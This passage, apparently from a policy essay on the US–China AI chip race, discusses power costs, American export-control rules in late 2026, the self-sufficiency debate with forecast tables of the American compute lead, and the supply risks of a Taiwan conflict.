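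China can build power plants quickly, and some analysts expect this to make up for less efficient chips, but more electricity would not give China more chips. Blablová and Rahman's figures show that Huawei's older Ascend 910B needs about 2.2 times as much electricity as a B300 for the same arithmetic. China could probably supply the extra power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

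Cheap power doesn't save much money either. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Horinger's computing equipment costs about $120 million a year, or $600 million over five years. That is less than a tenth of what the site cost to build, though cooling would add to the bill.

Electricity would matter much more if long waits for grid connections left American companies with chips they could not power. China's ability to add power quickly would then narrow the gap in working compute. But this would help China mainly if the contest lasted several years.

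### American rules in December 2026

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, but in November it made renting chips harder.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | American rule |
|---|---|
| Buy an H200 or a weaker chip | BIS considers each application |
| Buy a stronger chip | BIS normally refuses |
| Install advanced chips in its own data centre abroad | It needs a licence |
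| Rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute abroad | The data centre's supplier needs a licence, except for recommender systems |
| Have advanced AI chips made at TSMC or another foreign factory | Prohibited, with fewer ways round the rule since November |
| Buy high-bandwidth memory separately | Restricted since the end of 2024 |

The H200 rule could add more to China's compute than several years of work on its own factories. Before January, officials began with a presumption of refusing H200 sales to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

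The November rule also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which included a separate export category for model weights. BIS had never enforced it. The new rule is provisional, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of deals and restrictions, because the White House is worried about Chinese retaliation and keeps changing which advisers it listens to.

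### Do the controls help China become self-sufficient?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they would have less reason to buy from Huawei, and the United States could use their dependence later. Huawei's Eric Xu gave this argument some support in 2025 when, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, he told an audience that the controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete.

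Other signs also point to faster progress. CXMT could devote 20 times as much factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it did at the end of 2025. Huawei is building its own chip factories, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Chinese developers that have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Nvidia improved its software in much the same way.

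But China might pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. When the United States allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. McGuire thinks this was a bargaining tactic to get better chips. If Beijing was protecting Huawei instead, selling more American chips would not have made China give up on making its own chips.

Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the US government blocks smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws permission for H200 sales.

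| American lead in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is completely right, strict controls guarantee fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and looser ones guarantee slow growth. The American lead in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy. If he is only partly right, strict controls produce the larger lead. On these figures, the self-sufficiency argument is not a good reason to loosen controls before 2030, although the figures are forecasts and leave out the revenue American companies would lose.

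The argument is stronger for a takeoff in the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, the factory capacity it devotes to high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but far more than 1%, and China might have its own advanced lithography machines some years later. By then, the industry China built in response to the controls would be permanent, and Washington would have used up its influence over it.

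After four years of export controls, China has not replaced foreign chips as quickly as earlier cases might suggest. German chemists had already built a working ammonia plant by 1914, whereas Chinese engineers know in principle how to make better chips but lack the machines, which took foreign companies decades to develop. China has still kept its models within about seven months of American ones, partly through distillation, so the chip shortage has so far held back its AI much less than its computing power.

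### Taiwan and the American supply

The United States also depends on the factories in Taiwan, whose supply it could lose. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. American factories now under construction should raise the country's chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, notes that this would still be only about 10% of world output.

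American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from there, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. That share is small, but it may include items that are hard to replace.

A war over Taiwan would probably hurt China's economy more than America's. A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that China's exposure is 2.7 times America's by tracing chips through input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. This greater exposure gives Beijing a reason not to start a war, and American intelligence agencies do not think it currently plans to invade in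 2027.

These figures cover whole economies, including cars, phones and household appliances. For AI chips alone, a war could hurt the United States more than China. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose access to Taiwan's production, while China's own factories would be hard to stop without bombing them. Nvidia relies on Taiwan's TSMC, whereas Huawei now relies mostly on China's SMIC.

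Even so, China would not catch up quickly. By Zakaria's count, the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. If Taiwan's factories stopped at the start of 2027, Huawei would add less than 3% of that total each year at its current output, so a takeoff in the next two years would begin with the American lead almost intact. A longer stoppage would be more dangerous for the United States. If Huawei reached 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, it could make as many as the United States has now in about two more years, and many of the American chips would by then be wearing out.
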